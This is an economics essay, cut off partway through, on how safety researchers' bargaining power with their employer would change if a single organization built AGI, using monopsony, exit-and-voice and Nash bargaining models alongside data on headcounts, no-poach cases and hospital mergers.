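# Safety researchers' bargaining power when one organization builds AGI

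## Monopsony and the single AGI project

AI safety researchers study advanced AI systems to find, measure and reduce their dangers. Like other employees, they have some bargaining power, and can sometimes get a reluctant employer to make concessions such as running more tests, delaying a release or letting them warn outsiders about a fault. Part of that power comes from being able to work elsewhere. If one organization came to build all of the most capable AI, many of the other places they could work might close or lose access to the systems worth studying.

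A safety researcher who has seen the results of a half-finished training run (the long computation that turns data into a new model) may think it should stop, while her managers want to continue. If several companies compete for people like her, she can threaten to join another one, and her managers have to consider the risk of losing her. If only one organization is building AGI, she could still resign and live well as a programmer, but no other employer would need the skill she has spent years acquiring, and her managers would know this. They might also dismiss her. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's corporate interests.

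Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson introduced the term in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) as the counterpart of monopoly, where there is one seller. Economists have since used it mostly for labour markets with one employer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory pays ten researchers $300,000 each and must offer $310,000 to attract an eleventh. If it has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh costs it $310,000 plus a $10,000 raise for each of the other ten, or $410,000. It will hire her only if her work is worth at least that much to it. It therefore hires fewer researchers than it would if it had to compete for them, and pays them less than the last recruit's work is worth. Where many laboratories compete, none can hold pay down for long, because a rival will offer more.

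A safety researcher might not lose any pay, since a single AGI project could be rich and generous, but the researcher in the example wants a say over the training run. Robinson's theory is about wages. Extending it to working conditions is a modest inference, because a company that must compete for staff has to compete on whatever they care about, and some safety researchers care a good deal about whether anyone acts on their findings.

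Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary in how much they require. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a demanding one: a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Taken literally, that includes safety research. A project that had reached AGI in this sense could replace its safety researchers with machines, so they have bargaining power mostly in the months or years before then.

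A single AGI project is a private, national or international organization that alone develops the most capable AI the researchers concerned could realistically be hired to work on. The definition depends on who could hire them because an American researcher, for example, may have no realistic prospect of a job at a Chinese laboratory, even if there are many.

### Exit and voice

The researcher's two choices are usually called exit and voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, party or state that people depend on gets worse, they can leave (exit) or object and try to change it from within (voice).

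Hirschman saw that the possibility of exit can strengthen or weaken voice. A complaint carries more weight from somebody who can credibly leave. But when leaving is easy, an organization can end up with few complaints, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of his cases was the Nigerian railways, where service stayed poor despite competition from lorries because the shippers who would have made the most trouble had switched to the road.

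Staff at AI companies have often used both exit and voice. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard recalls that senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. Brookings' *Researchers united* lists cases of voice. AI staff have opposed military contracts, asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company, and forced the return of a chief executive dismissed by the board by threatening to leave en masse. *Researchers united* attributes this power to supply and demand, which may hold for AI staff in general but not for safety staff. In the discussion under *AI safety has 12 months left*, one contributor argued that safety researchers never had any leverage, and that labour relations would really shift only if AI replaced the star researchers who make systems more capable.

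With a single project, safety researchers could not threaten to join a competitor, but the project would also stop losing them to one. The people who founded Anthropic would have had to stay and argue, or give up building advanced AI. It is impossible to know whether they would have achieved more from inside, but there are reasons to doubt it. Managers have less reason to listen to a researcher if they would lose little when she resigned. The founding of Anthropic also gave OpenAI's remaining staff another place to go, and nobody could create such an alternative if a single project controlled the necessary chips.

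### How one project could come about

In October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still separate companies, competing with one another and with several others. A single AGI project could emerge if the leading laboratories merged, a government took them over, several governments set up a consortium, or one company got well ahead of the rest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly went over similar ground with his staff in the middle of that month. The Information, a technology news outlet, broke the story on 19 October, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência artificial*, and it relied on people familiar with the meeting, so the details deserve some caution. As Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026) retells it, Altman described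 three ways in which the race for the most advanced AI could end:

- An international watchdog, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power.
- The leading laboratories would merge into one organization along the lines of CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
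- One developer would build a system able to improve itself, gain an ever larger economic lead and cut its rivals off from the chips that they need. He called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Sam Altman said of an ending in which one company dominates all rivals, "Obviously I think that one's terrible" (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*). He seems to have favoured the watchdog ending, and OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to support.

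For a safety researcher, a merger resembles a single winner because each would leave one developer, although only the single winner struck Altman as terrible. A watchdog would leave several developers in business and would itself need people who can examine AI systems.

The closest thing to a merger so far is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. The three companies would remain separate employers, so Infobae's description of the body as a reduced version of the CERN idea fits employment poorly.

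Nationalization can be partial. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and argues that the process starts with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and national-security vetoes. President Trump has spoken warmly of making the public a partner in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A public shareholding would not by itself remove any employer, but government control of computing power might. The Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, gives him authority over the distribution of essential supplies, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could use it to monopolize computing resources. Other companies would stay in private hands but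 in effect could no longer train frontier models. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is in dispute. Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory" (quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

Forethought's note on an international consortium lists at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development among its aims, because a developer without competitors could slow down, or pause for a few months, at the most dangerous stage. The consortium would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, and under the draft treaty, developers would need the project's approval for training that used more than 10^27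 computing operations. The project would contract the work out to "a company or companies". If it used several companies, researchers could still have more than one possible employer, provided that the contractors were free to hire each other's staff.

The same note suggests that states would bargain over skilled people. Other countries could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on an American project, and the United States might join a consortium partly to recruit excellent researchers who would be reluctant to work for its government alone. If so, researchers would probably have the most influence over a consortium's terms while it was still hiring. The note tentatively favors an international project, but its author has grown more hesitant since first writing it, in part because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

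### The case for and against consolidation

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that any of these routes is inevitable. They grant that rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but if the revenues from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two projects could split the market and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly, and governments can get what they want through defence contracts. If one company pulled far ahead, they think outside oversight, or a duty to sell access to models nearly as good as its best, could limit its lead.

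They mainly ask whether one Western project would be better than several. The clearest benefit of a single project is less racing between Western companies, since a company in a race has a reason to skimp on safety. They suspect this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. These are all reasons to employ safety researchers that a single project would lack.

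Hadshar and Davidson weigh this benefit against a greater concentration of power. The project would command more resources than any one company does now and work more closely with the US government, while the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. Fewer outsiders would have the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Hadshar and Davidson are partly worried about "secret loyalties", AI systems that somebody has covertly built to serve one person or group. But the point also applies to a researcher who speaks out to stop a training run, because fewer people outside the project would be able to judge whether she is right.

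A single AGI project could have checks and balances built into its design. One argument is that these would depend on policy rather than on the need to survive competition, and the people in charge could more easily reverse them. Promises to the project's staff would presumably have the same weakness.

Hadshar and Davidson reach no firm answer on two further questions. A merged American effort might lengthen the US lead over China and so allow a slower pace, or it might provoke China into speeding up. It would probably be harder to steal from, but also a more tempting target. They call their work a rough research note and say it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is probably net bad because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below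 10 percent, lower than many others do. Readers with a higher estimate have reason to give more weight to the reduction in racing.

Formal economics has since strengthened that side of the case. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. With the industry's total resources held fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether it takes part or not, so it "may as well participate" in the hope of winning (UChicago Harris, 2026).

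This research supports several policies, not just merging all the firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, binding commitments to caution, and a careful public project that competes with private firms each improve welfare in some environments.

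In *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the three coauthors, the danger also comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. The two models therefore differ on whether five competitors are worse than two, and the case for going from several companies to a few depends on which model better describes the AI industry.

The players in the 2026 model are firms, and each chooses its own balance between speed and safety. Consolidation helps in the model because a firm with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry. But the managers of a single project might still hurry, out of ambition or fear of China, and safety would then depend heavily on whether safety researchers could make them slow down. Nobody appears to have published a study of how having only one possible employer would affect the researchers' power to do this.

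## How many employers would be left for safety researchers

Even if one organization built all of the most capable AI, universities, nonprofits and government institutes would presumably still hire people who study AI safety, and banks and software companies would hire those who write good code. But the organization would have to compete with these employers only if its researchers were willing to take the jobs, and some might consider a university post a poor substitute.

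### Where the labour market ends

Economists use a thought experiment to decide which employers belong to the same labour market. They imagine that one owner controls a group of employers and makes a small, lasting pay cut, usually of 5 percent. If enough workers would leave to make the cut unprofitable, the group is too small to be the whole market. They then add the employers those workers would join and repeat the exercise until the cut would be profitable.

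Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of laboratories with a single owner employs ten specialists at $300,000 each, and that each one's work is worth $360,000. The owner gains $60,000 per specialist, or $600,000 in total. A 5 percent cut lowers pay to $285,000 and raises the gain to $75,000 per specialist. If two specialists leave because of the cut, the owner still gains $600,000 from the remaining eight and breaks even. If only one leaves, the cut is profitable, and the laboratories count as a separate labor market. If three leave, the owner gains less than before, and the market must include other employers.

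The test also works for terms of employment other than pay. The US antitrust agencies' *Merger Guidelines* (2023) treat a worsening of other terms much like a change in price. For safety researchers, the labour market may be wide when the test is applied to salary but very narrow when it is applied to influence. A single AGI project that cut pay by 5 percent might lose engineers to banks. If it instead took their warnings a little less seriously, a bank could not offer them more influence, since it has no AGI for them to make safe.

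No one has published an estimate of how many safety researchers would leave after either kind of cut, but headcounts are available as a cruder guide.

### Headcounts and concentration

In September 2025 about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety at nearly 70 organizations, and roughly 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had about 50 technical staff. Anthropic had 40 people working on technical safety, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had 31. These figures are all estimates, mostly from the organizations' websites, and they leave out many academics who do similar work but don't call it AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is counted as having 10 people but probably had 18.

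A newer count found far more safety staff at the companies. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column from March 2026. Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, including security staff, people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, and fellows on temporary contracts. Its figure for Anthropic was 119, three times the earlier one, but Anthropic said that this "materially understates" the number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought their figures were too low, but none of the three would give its own.

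The leading companies' share of technical safety staff is thus very uncertain. It is about a seventh based on the 2025 figures. Combining Glass.ai's count of 373 with the 2025 count for outside organizations raises it to about two-fifths, but this mixes a broad definition of safety work with a narrower one.

Antitrust authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which here is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of the workforce. Four employers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A single employer gives 100 squared, or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same concentration, so 3,000 corresponds to a little over three.

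The *Merger Guidelines* call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, so if the employers with 40 and 30 percent merged, the index would rise by 2,400 points, to 5,400. The guidelines apply to employers competing for workers as well as to companies competing for customers.

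For safety researchers the result depends almost entirely on which employers are in the market:

| Employers in the market | Index |
|---|---|
| All technical safety organizations, September 2025 | about 320 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, same figures | about 3,400 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, Glass.ai's figures | at least 2,560 |
| A single AGI project and nobody else | 10,000 |

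The third row is a minimum because Anthropic is the only company whose individual Glass.ai figure is public. The index is lowest if the other three companies split the remaining 254 people equally.

If the leading companies merged and every outside organization survived, the index for the whole field would rise only from about 320 to about 460 on the 2025 figures, far below the agencies' threshold. With Glass.ai's larger numbers for the companies, it would reach about 1,800, right at the threshold. A single AGI project would probably not have much power over researchers' pay if METR or a university is a full substitute for Anthropic, but it would probably have a great deal if only another frontier developer is a substitute, in which case the market is already highly concentrated.

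The index has a weakness here because it counts people in jobs but not vacancies. A single researcher who left the project could probably find a job outside. But if all 373 people Glass.ai found wanted to leave at once, the outside organizations would have to grow by about 70 percent to hire them.

### Skills that transfer

Software engineering, statistics and computer security are useful almost anywhere. On one prominent careers board for people worried about AI risk, nearly half of the jobs at AI laboratories asked for security skills, and people with those skills can also work for banks, hospitals or armies. The project would have to pay such people roughly what they could earn elsewhere, even if no other organization were building AGI.

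Other work depends on model access, meaning permission to study a system's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training records and its use inside the company. A researcher who examines a model's internal workings for signs of deception can practise her methods on models with public weights, as many academics do. But she cannot check the project's newest system for deception without the project's permission. If she resigned, she would keep her skills but lose access to the system she most wanted to study. Her knowledge of the project's own tools and past training runs would be of little use to another employer and soon go out of date.

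There is some disagreement over how rare the underlying skill is. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) starts from the view that few organizations outside frontier laboratories and academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work quickly, then tests whether information-technology consultancies could, using staff résumés and a work trial of several days. Consultancies employ hundreds of thousands of people, so even a small capable fraction would add many possible employers, as well as possible replacements for anyone who left the project.

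Many safety researchers could instead do ordinary AI research, which is probably their best-paid alternative today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000. The number employers compete to hire may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust "sub-150" people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Consolidation would remove this alternative too, because the companies that offer these jobs would merge, close or fall behind, leaving the same single employer hiring researchers to make models more capable.

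### Where a researcher could go

University groups had about 130 of the 620 technical safety staff in the 2025 figures, which is probably an underestimate. They offer freedom to publish and, for a few, tenure. They have far less computing power than the companies and mostly study models that anyone can download. That is enough for much basic research, because a method for detecting deception in a small model may also work in a large one. But if the project's systems were several generations ahead of anything public, academics would have no way of checking whether their methods worked on them.

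Nonprofits are often keen to hire from the laboratories. Organizations across the field report that they have plenty of junior applicants but too few experienced researchers who can work unsupervised and guide junior colleagues. A senior researcher leaving the project would therefore have better prospects outside than a recent graduate. Policy researchers may lose the least by moving, because much of their work doesn't require access to models. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI, put a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programs have gone on to employers including Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

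Government institutes offer the work most similar to the companies' own. The UK institute examines some models before release, under agreements with their developers. In the United States, a draft bill would give the federal counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year. The bill would also require frontier developers to hire licensed outside organizations to audit them regularly, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Those auditors would need safety researchers even if they had only one developer to audit. But House Democrats signalled strong opposition to the draft, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might also hire safety researchers. Its staff would be less independent of the developers than a government institute's, because the companies want to create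 it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A nonprofit or an institute without legal powers can study unreleased models only if a developer agrees. At present, an evaluator shut out by one company can work with another, and the company that refuses may look bad beside its rivals. If there were only one AGI project, its refusal would end the evaluator's access to frontier systems. METR could still employ and pay a researcher who left the project, but it could give her access to the project's models only with the project's consent. An institute with a legal right to inspect the project's systems would not need that consent, so it would strengthen a researcher's position more than several nonprofits that rely on goodwill.

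Start-up laboratories currently offer researchers a chance to build advanced AI for a new employer. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 such "neolabs" that researchers founded over two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, reportedly raised $8 billion and says that a safe superintelligence is its only goal and only product. For a safety researcher who has fallen out with a large company, a laboratory like this is about the closest substitute available.

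Start-ups may not remain an alternative to the large companies for long. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. Within a year one co-founder had gone back to Meta, and in January 2026 another co-founder and the chief technology officer left for OpenAI, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* Safe Superintelligence lost a co-founder to Meta after Meta failed to buy the company. Such moves are good for the researchers who make them, because two employers are bidding for them. But they also suggest that large companies can take back the people who make a start-up worth joining.

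Money also limits the start-ups. They raised $23 billion over two years, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, initially planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 alone. If one project pulled far ahead or controlled the supply of chips, investors would have less reason to finance the others. Some start-ups might survive by working with weaker models, and would then resemble well-paid university groups.

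Foreign projects could in principle offer both model access and a fresh start. A French or Canadian researcher might be happy to work in either Paris or San Francisco. In China, Yaodong Yang at Peking University leads a group of about ten people working on technical safety. But secrecy rules might bar researchers who had worked on an American government project from joining a Chinese one, and many would refuse to go anyway. A consortium treaty like the one Forethought sketched would also end frontier training at other laboratories in every member country.

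### How AI workers have moved between companies

The most detailed evidence on how AI workers move between companies comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They searched the job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records from 58 countries for 213 terms related to AI. They then traced people who left an AI job at one listed company for a job at another between 2010 and 2022, treating the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia as separate markets.

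Hiring from AI jobs became much more concentrated. Among companies that hired anyone from an AI job, the top tenth took 55.8 percent of these workers in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. A US company with twice as many past AI hires as another could also expect slightly more than twice as many new ones. But AI hiring in 2022 was less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth took about 83 percent.

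The leading companies for AI workers also changed more often than those for other workers. Li and colleagues gave companies a high score if they recruited from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, about 27 percent of companies in the AI core dropped out from one year to the next, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those in the core for other workers. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US companies for AI workers in 2022, alongside technology companies such as Amazon and Alphabet.

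This is somewhat reassuring for engineers, because it means that companies well outside the technology industry have hired people with AI skills and that new employers have kept emerging. It is less reassuring for safety researchers, because the data don't separate safety work from other AI work and cover only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, universities, nonprofits and governments. The analysis also stops in 2022, before most companies had put generative AI to use.

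High turnover among employers in the 2010s is weak evidence about a market in which one organization controls the chips. Companies could enter the core in the 2010s because nobody stopped them from hiring AI staff and buying computing power, whereas a single AGI project might come about because somebody blocked its competitors from doing so. The turnover does suggest that concentration in hiring would not produce a single employer on its own.

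### Who would pay for training

Consolidation would also affect how many people become safety researchers. A student considering spending several years on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has to guess what the skill will be worth. If only one organization hires for it, that organization can wait until she has trained and then offer her little more than she would earn as a programmer. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Students who expect it may study something that more employers want, leaving fewer safety researchers.

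*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, 1999) gives a reason to expect the opposite from the employer. Gary Becker had argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that a company in a competitive labour market would never pay for general training, which is equally useful to other companies. Once trained, the worker could demand her full new value or leave, and the company would lose what it had spent. Acemoglu and Pischke showed that an employer with market power may pay for such training.

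Their argument uses three quantities. Let f(t) be the value of a worker's output after an amount of training t, w(t) her wage, and c(t) the cost of training her. The employer chooses t to maximize f(t) − w(t) − c(t). Under perfect competition w(t) equals f(t), which leaves nothing to cover the cost of training. Market power lets the employer pay less than f(t), but the employer gains from training her only if the gap between her output and her wage widens as she learns more. If the gap is $60,000 whatever she knows, the employer gains nothing by training her.

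An employer might pay $20,000 for a course that raises the value of a researcher's work from $360,000 to $400,000. If rival laboratories would bid her pay up by the whole $40,000, the employer loses the $20,000 it spent. If her only other offers are from banks that do not care about the course, the employer might raise her pay by $10,000 and keep the other $30,000, which leaves it $10,000 ahead after paying for the course. A single AGI project fits the second case well, because knowing how to examine frontier models would raise a researcher's value to the project far more than her value to anyone else.

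Both predictions can be right, because the employer would gain the return on training that students would lose. Fewer people would train at their own expense, and the project would train more of those it had already hired. The total number of safety researchers might not fall, but their bargaining power probably would, because people trained inside the project would know its methods best, have fewer contacts elsewhere and depend on it for further training. The project would also decide what they learned, and it might prefer to teach skills that make its products more reliable rather than skills that could be used to justify stopping a training run.

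Much of the training now takes place outside the companies. In 2026 about 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships, and many of these programs accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Donors pay for much of this training, so the fellows risk less of their own money than the student in the example. Many of them also want to reduce the dangers of AI more than they want a high salary. They might keep entering the field even if only one employer remained. But people with that motive would care whether the employer listened to its safety staff, and a reputation for ignoring them could discourage applicants as much as low pay would.

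The time required discourages both kinds of investment. A degree or a long apprenticeship takes years to become useful, and a project that expected AI systems to do its safety research within months would have little reason to train anyone.

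## How losing other employers weakens one researcher's bargaining position

A safety researcher can bargain over more than salary. She may want managers to delay a training run until she has finished her tests, give her more computing power, grant her access to models, or let her publish her findings. Managers who would give her a raise may still refuse to stop a run. Economists use a pay rule for employers that set one rate for everybody and a bargaining rule for specialists who negotiate their own terms. Both rules suggest that she would get less from a single project than from one of several competing laboratories, but they differ on how much less.

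### When the employer sets one rate

An employer's market power depends on how much it must raise pay to hire more people. Economists measure this with the labour-supply elasticity, e, the percentage change in an employer's workforce when it changes pay by one percent. The laboratory that paid ten researchers $300,000 each had to raise everyone's pay to $310,000 to attract an eleventh. That is a 3.3 percent raise for a 10 percent larger workforce, so its elasticity was about 3.

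To grow by one percent, an employer has to raise everyone's pay by 1/e percent. Each recruit therefore costs it her own pay multiplied by (1 + 1/e). It stops hiring when that cost equals the value of the last recruit's output, which gives the pay rule:

pay = value of output × e / (1 + e)

At an elasticity of 3, a researcher earns 75 percent of the value of her work, close to the laboratory's $310,000 out of $410,000. If her work is worth $400,000, she earns $320,000 (80 percent) at an elasticity of 4 and $200,000 (50 percent) at an elasticity of 1. Under perfect competition the elasticity is infinite, and she earns the full value of her work.

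Consolidation lowers the elasticity (how readily workers leave over pay) for people whose alternatives disappear. It might hardly change for security engineers, who could still work at a bank, but it could fall a lot for someone who studies the inner workings of frontier models. Some safety researchers may already have a low elasticity, because a person who took the job to reduce the dangers of AI is unlikely to quit over 5 percent of her salary.

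The rule can't provide a figure for influence because nobody has measured how readily researchers would leave if managers took their warnings less seriously. It also assumes that the employer offers everyone the same terms, but managers decide about delays case by case, often after talking to a few people they know well. A two-party bargaining model fits those decisions better.

### Splitting the gains from an agreement

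The usual starting point is a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let V be the total value of an agreement to the researcher and the project together. R is her outside option, the best position she could take on leaving, and P is the project's fallback, what it would still get if she stopped working. They have something to gain from agreeing only if V is larger than R + P. If they have equal bargaining strength, they split the difference:

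her share = R + ½(V − R − P)

Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, (x − R)(V − x − P), where x is her share. The gains always add up to V − R − P, so their product is largest when each side gains half of that amount.

In this example, V is 100 and P is 20, in invented points that cover pay, delay and everything else she might win. If a rival laboratory would give her a position worth 60, there are 20 points left to split, and her half brings her total to 70. If the rival closes and her best alternative is worth only 10, there are 70 points to split, and her half brings her total to 45. She loses 25 points to the project even though her work is as useful as before.

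The formula doesn't specify which part of her package shrinks. A rich project might prefer to leave her salary alone and take all 25 points out of her say over training runs. A study of salaries would then miss the change.

### Poor alternatives may not matter

By Nash's rule, she gets half a point less for each point she loses in outside options. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled the haggling step by step, with two sides taking turns to make offers. In one version, where the two sides want to settle because delay leaves them worse off, they found that outside options only set a minimum, which differs from Nash's rule. If the two sides would otherwise split 100 points evenly, an alternative worth 40 changes nothing, because her managers know she would never leave for 40 when she can get 50 by staying. An alternative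 worth 60 gets her 60, since the project has to match it to keep her.

Applied to the same researcher, the two rules give different shares:

| Her outside option | Her share by Nash's rule, with P = 20 | Her share if outside options are only a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 50 |

Losing the rival laboratory lowers her share by 25 points under Nash's rule, but by only 10 if outside options just set a minimum on what she receives. In the second case, she would lose nothing if her best alternative had been worth only 40. This is a serious objection to the idea that consolidation must weaken safety researchers, since many of them may never have had an alternative good enough to raise their share.

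The prediction that poor alternatives are irrelevant to the deal has some experimental support. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had people bargain under conditions where this prediction and the conventional one imply different deals, and it performed well in comparison.

But Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky also analysed a version in which the two sides want to settle because the talks might collapse. What each side would have after a collapse then directly affects the split, as in Nash's rule. So the right model for a safety researcher depends on how her arguments with managers tend to end. A poor alternative may do her little harm if the arguments can drag on for months while she keeps her job, but she has to think about where she would go next if her managers might dismiss her partway through, as OpenAI did with its three researchers in October 2026.

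The even split also assumes that neither side gains anything during the argument, but a training run usually continues while people argue about it. Suppose the continuing run is worth 40 points to the project and nothing to her. They would then split only the remaining 60, and she would get 30. An outside option of 40, which was irrelevant before, would now raise her share to 40, so losing it would cost her 10 points. The objection is therefore stronger when the run has to wait for her approval than when managers can continue without it.

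A researcher's bargaining power also depends on when she can leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that the standard result applies when a player can leave only after rejecting an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve its terms. If the researcher could instead leave as soon as her managers refused her demand, more than one outcome would be possible, and in some of them her managers would take her threat to leave seriously. A rival's job offer that expires on Friday might put her in that position. If only one project were building AGI, its staff would get no such offers from other frontier laboratories.

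An outside option can even leave the person who has it worse off. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* shows that this can happen when leaving would reduce the two sides' combined payoff very little. Suppose a researcher and the project have 100 points to divide, her resignation would give her 40 and leave the project with 55, and each rejected offer reduces the value to both sides by a tenth. If everyone expects her to resign as soon as an offer fails, the project will offer her only 40, and she can ask for no more than 45. If each side is equally likely to make the offer, she gets 42.5 on average, less than the 50 she would have got with no alternative. This is only one of several possible outcomes in Watson's model, but it seems most relevant to researchers whom the project could easily replace.

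A second employer may also be worth having even if it could never outbid the first. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who faces two buyers. If the seller is a researcher whose work is worth 100 to one laboratory and 40 to another, the outside option principle gives her 50, the same as if the weaker laboratory did not exist. That is one equilibrium, but when all sides are patient there are others in which she gets anything between 50 and 100. Theory alone therefore cannot determine how much she would lose if the weaker laboratory disappeared.

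### What happened to pay

Four groups of economists have studied how pay changes when workers' alternatives improve or get worse. None looked at AI safety, but in each case the workers' alternatives changed for reasons outside their control, so the results are more informative than a simple comparison of well-paid and badly paid people.

The closest match by occupation is a set of secret agreements among Silicon Valley technology companies not to recruit one another's staff. Gibson reproduces emails about one incident in an early presentation of his research. After a Google recruiter approached an Apple employee, Steve Jobs of Apple wrote to Eric Schmidt of Google, "I would be very pleased if your recruiting department would stop doing this." Schmidt apologized and promised to dismiss the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

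The US Department of Justice began investigating no-poach agreements among technology companies in 2009. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used Glassdoor salary reports to compare the colluding companies with others, including Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the investigation. He estimates that the agreements lowered the colluding companies' salaries by 5.6 percent. That came to around $28,000 per affected worker over five years, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. Workers lost at least $3.1 billion in total, and the companies paid $435 million in damages.

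Gibson writes in IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* that he found even the earlier estimate of about 5 percent surprisingly large. Of the affected workers, 88 percent had a degree, and many employers can use broad skills such as software engineering. These workers could still have joined Amazon or Microsoft, but losing only some of their possible employers reduced their pay.

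Contractors in an AGI consortium could make the same kind of promise, and their researchers would then lose much of the benefit of having several employers.

Hospital mergers are closer to what would happen if AI laboratories combined. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) compares pay growth in US areas where hospitals merged between 2000 and 2010 with pay growth in areas that had no mergers. It groups staff by how much their skills tied them to hospitals. Cafeteria and laundry workers could find similar work almost anywhere, office staff in skilled jobs had fewer options, and nurses and pharmacy workers depended on hospitals the most.

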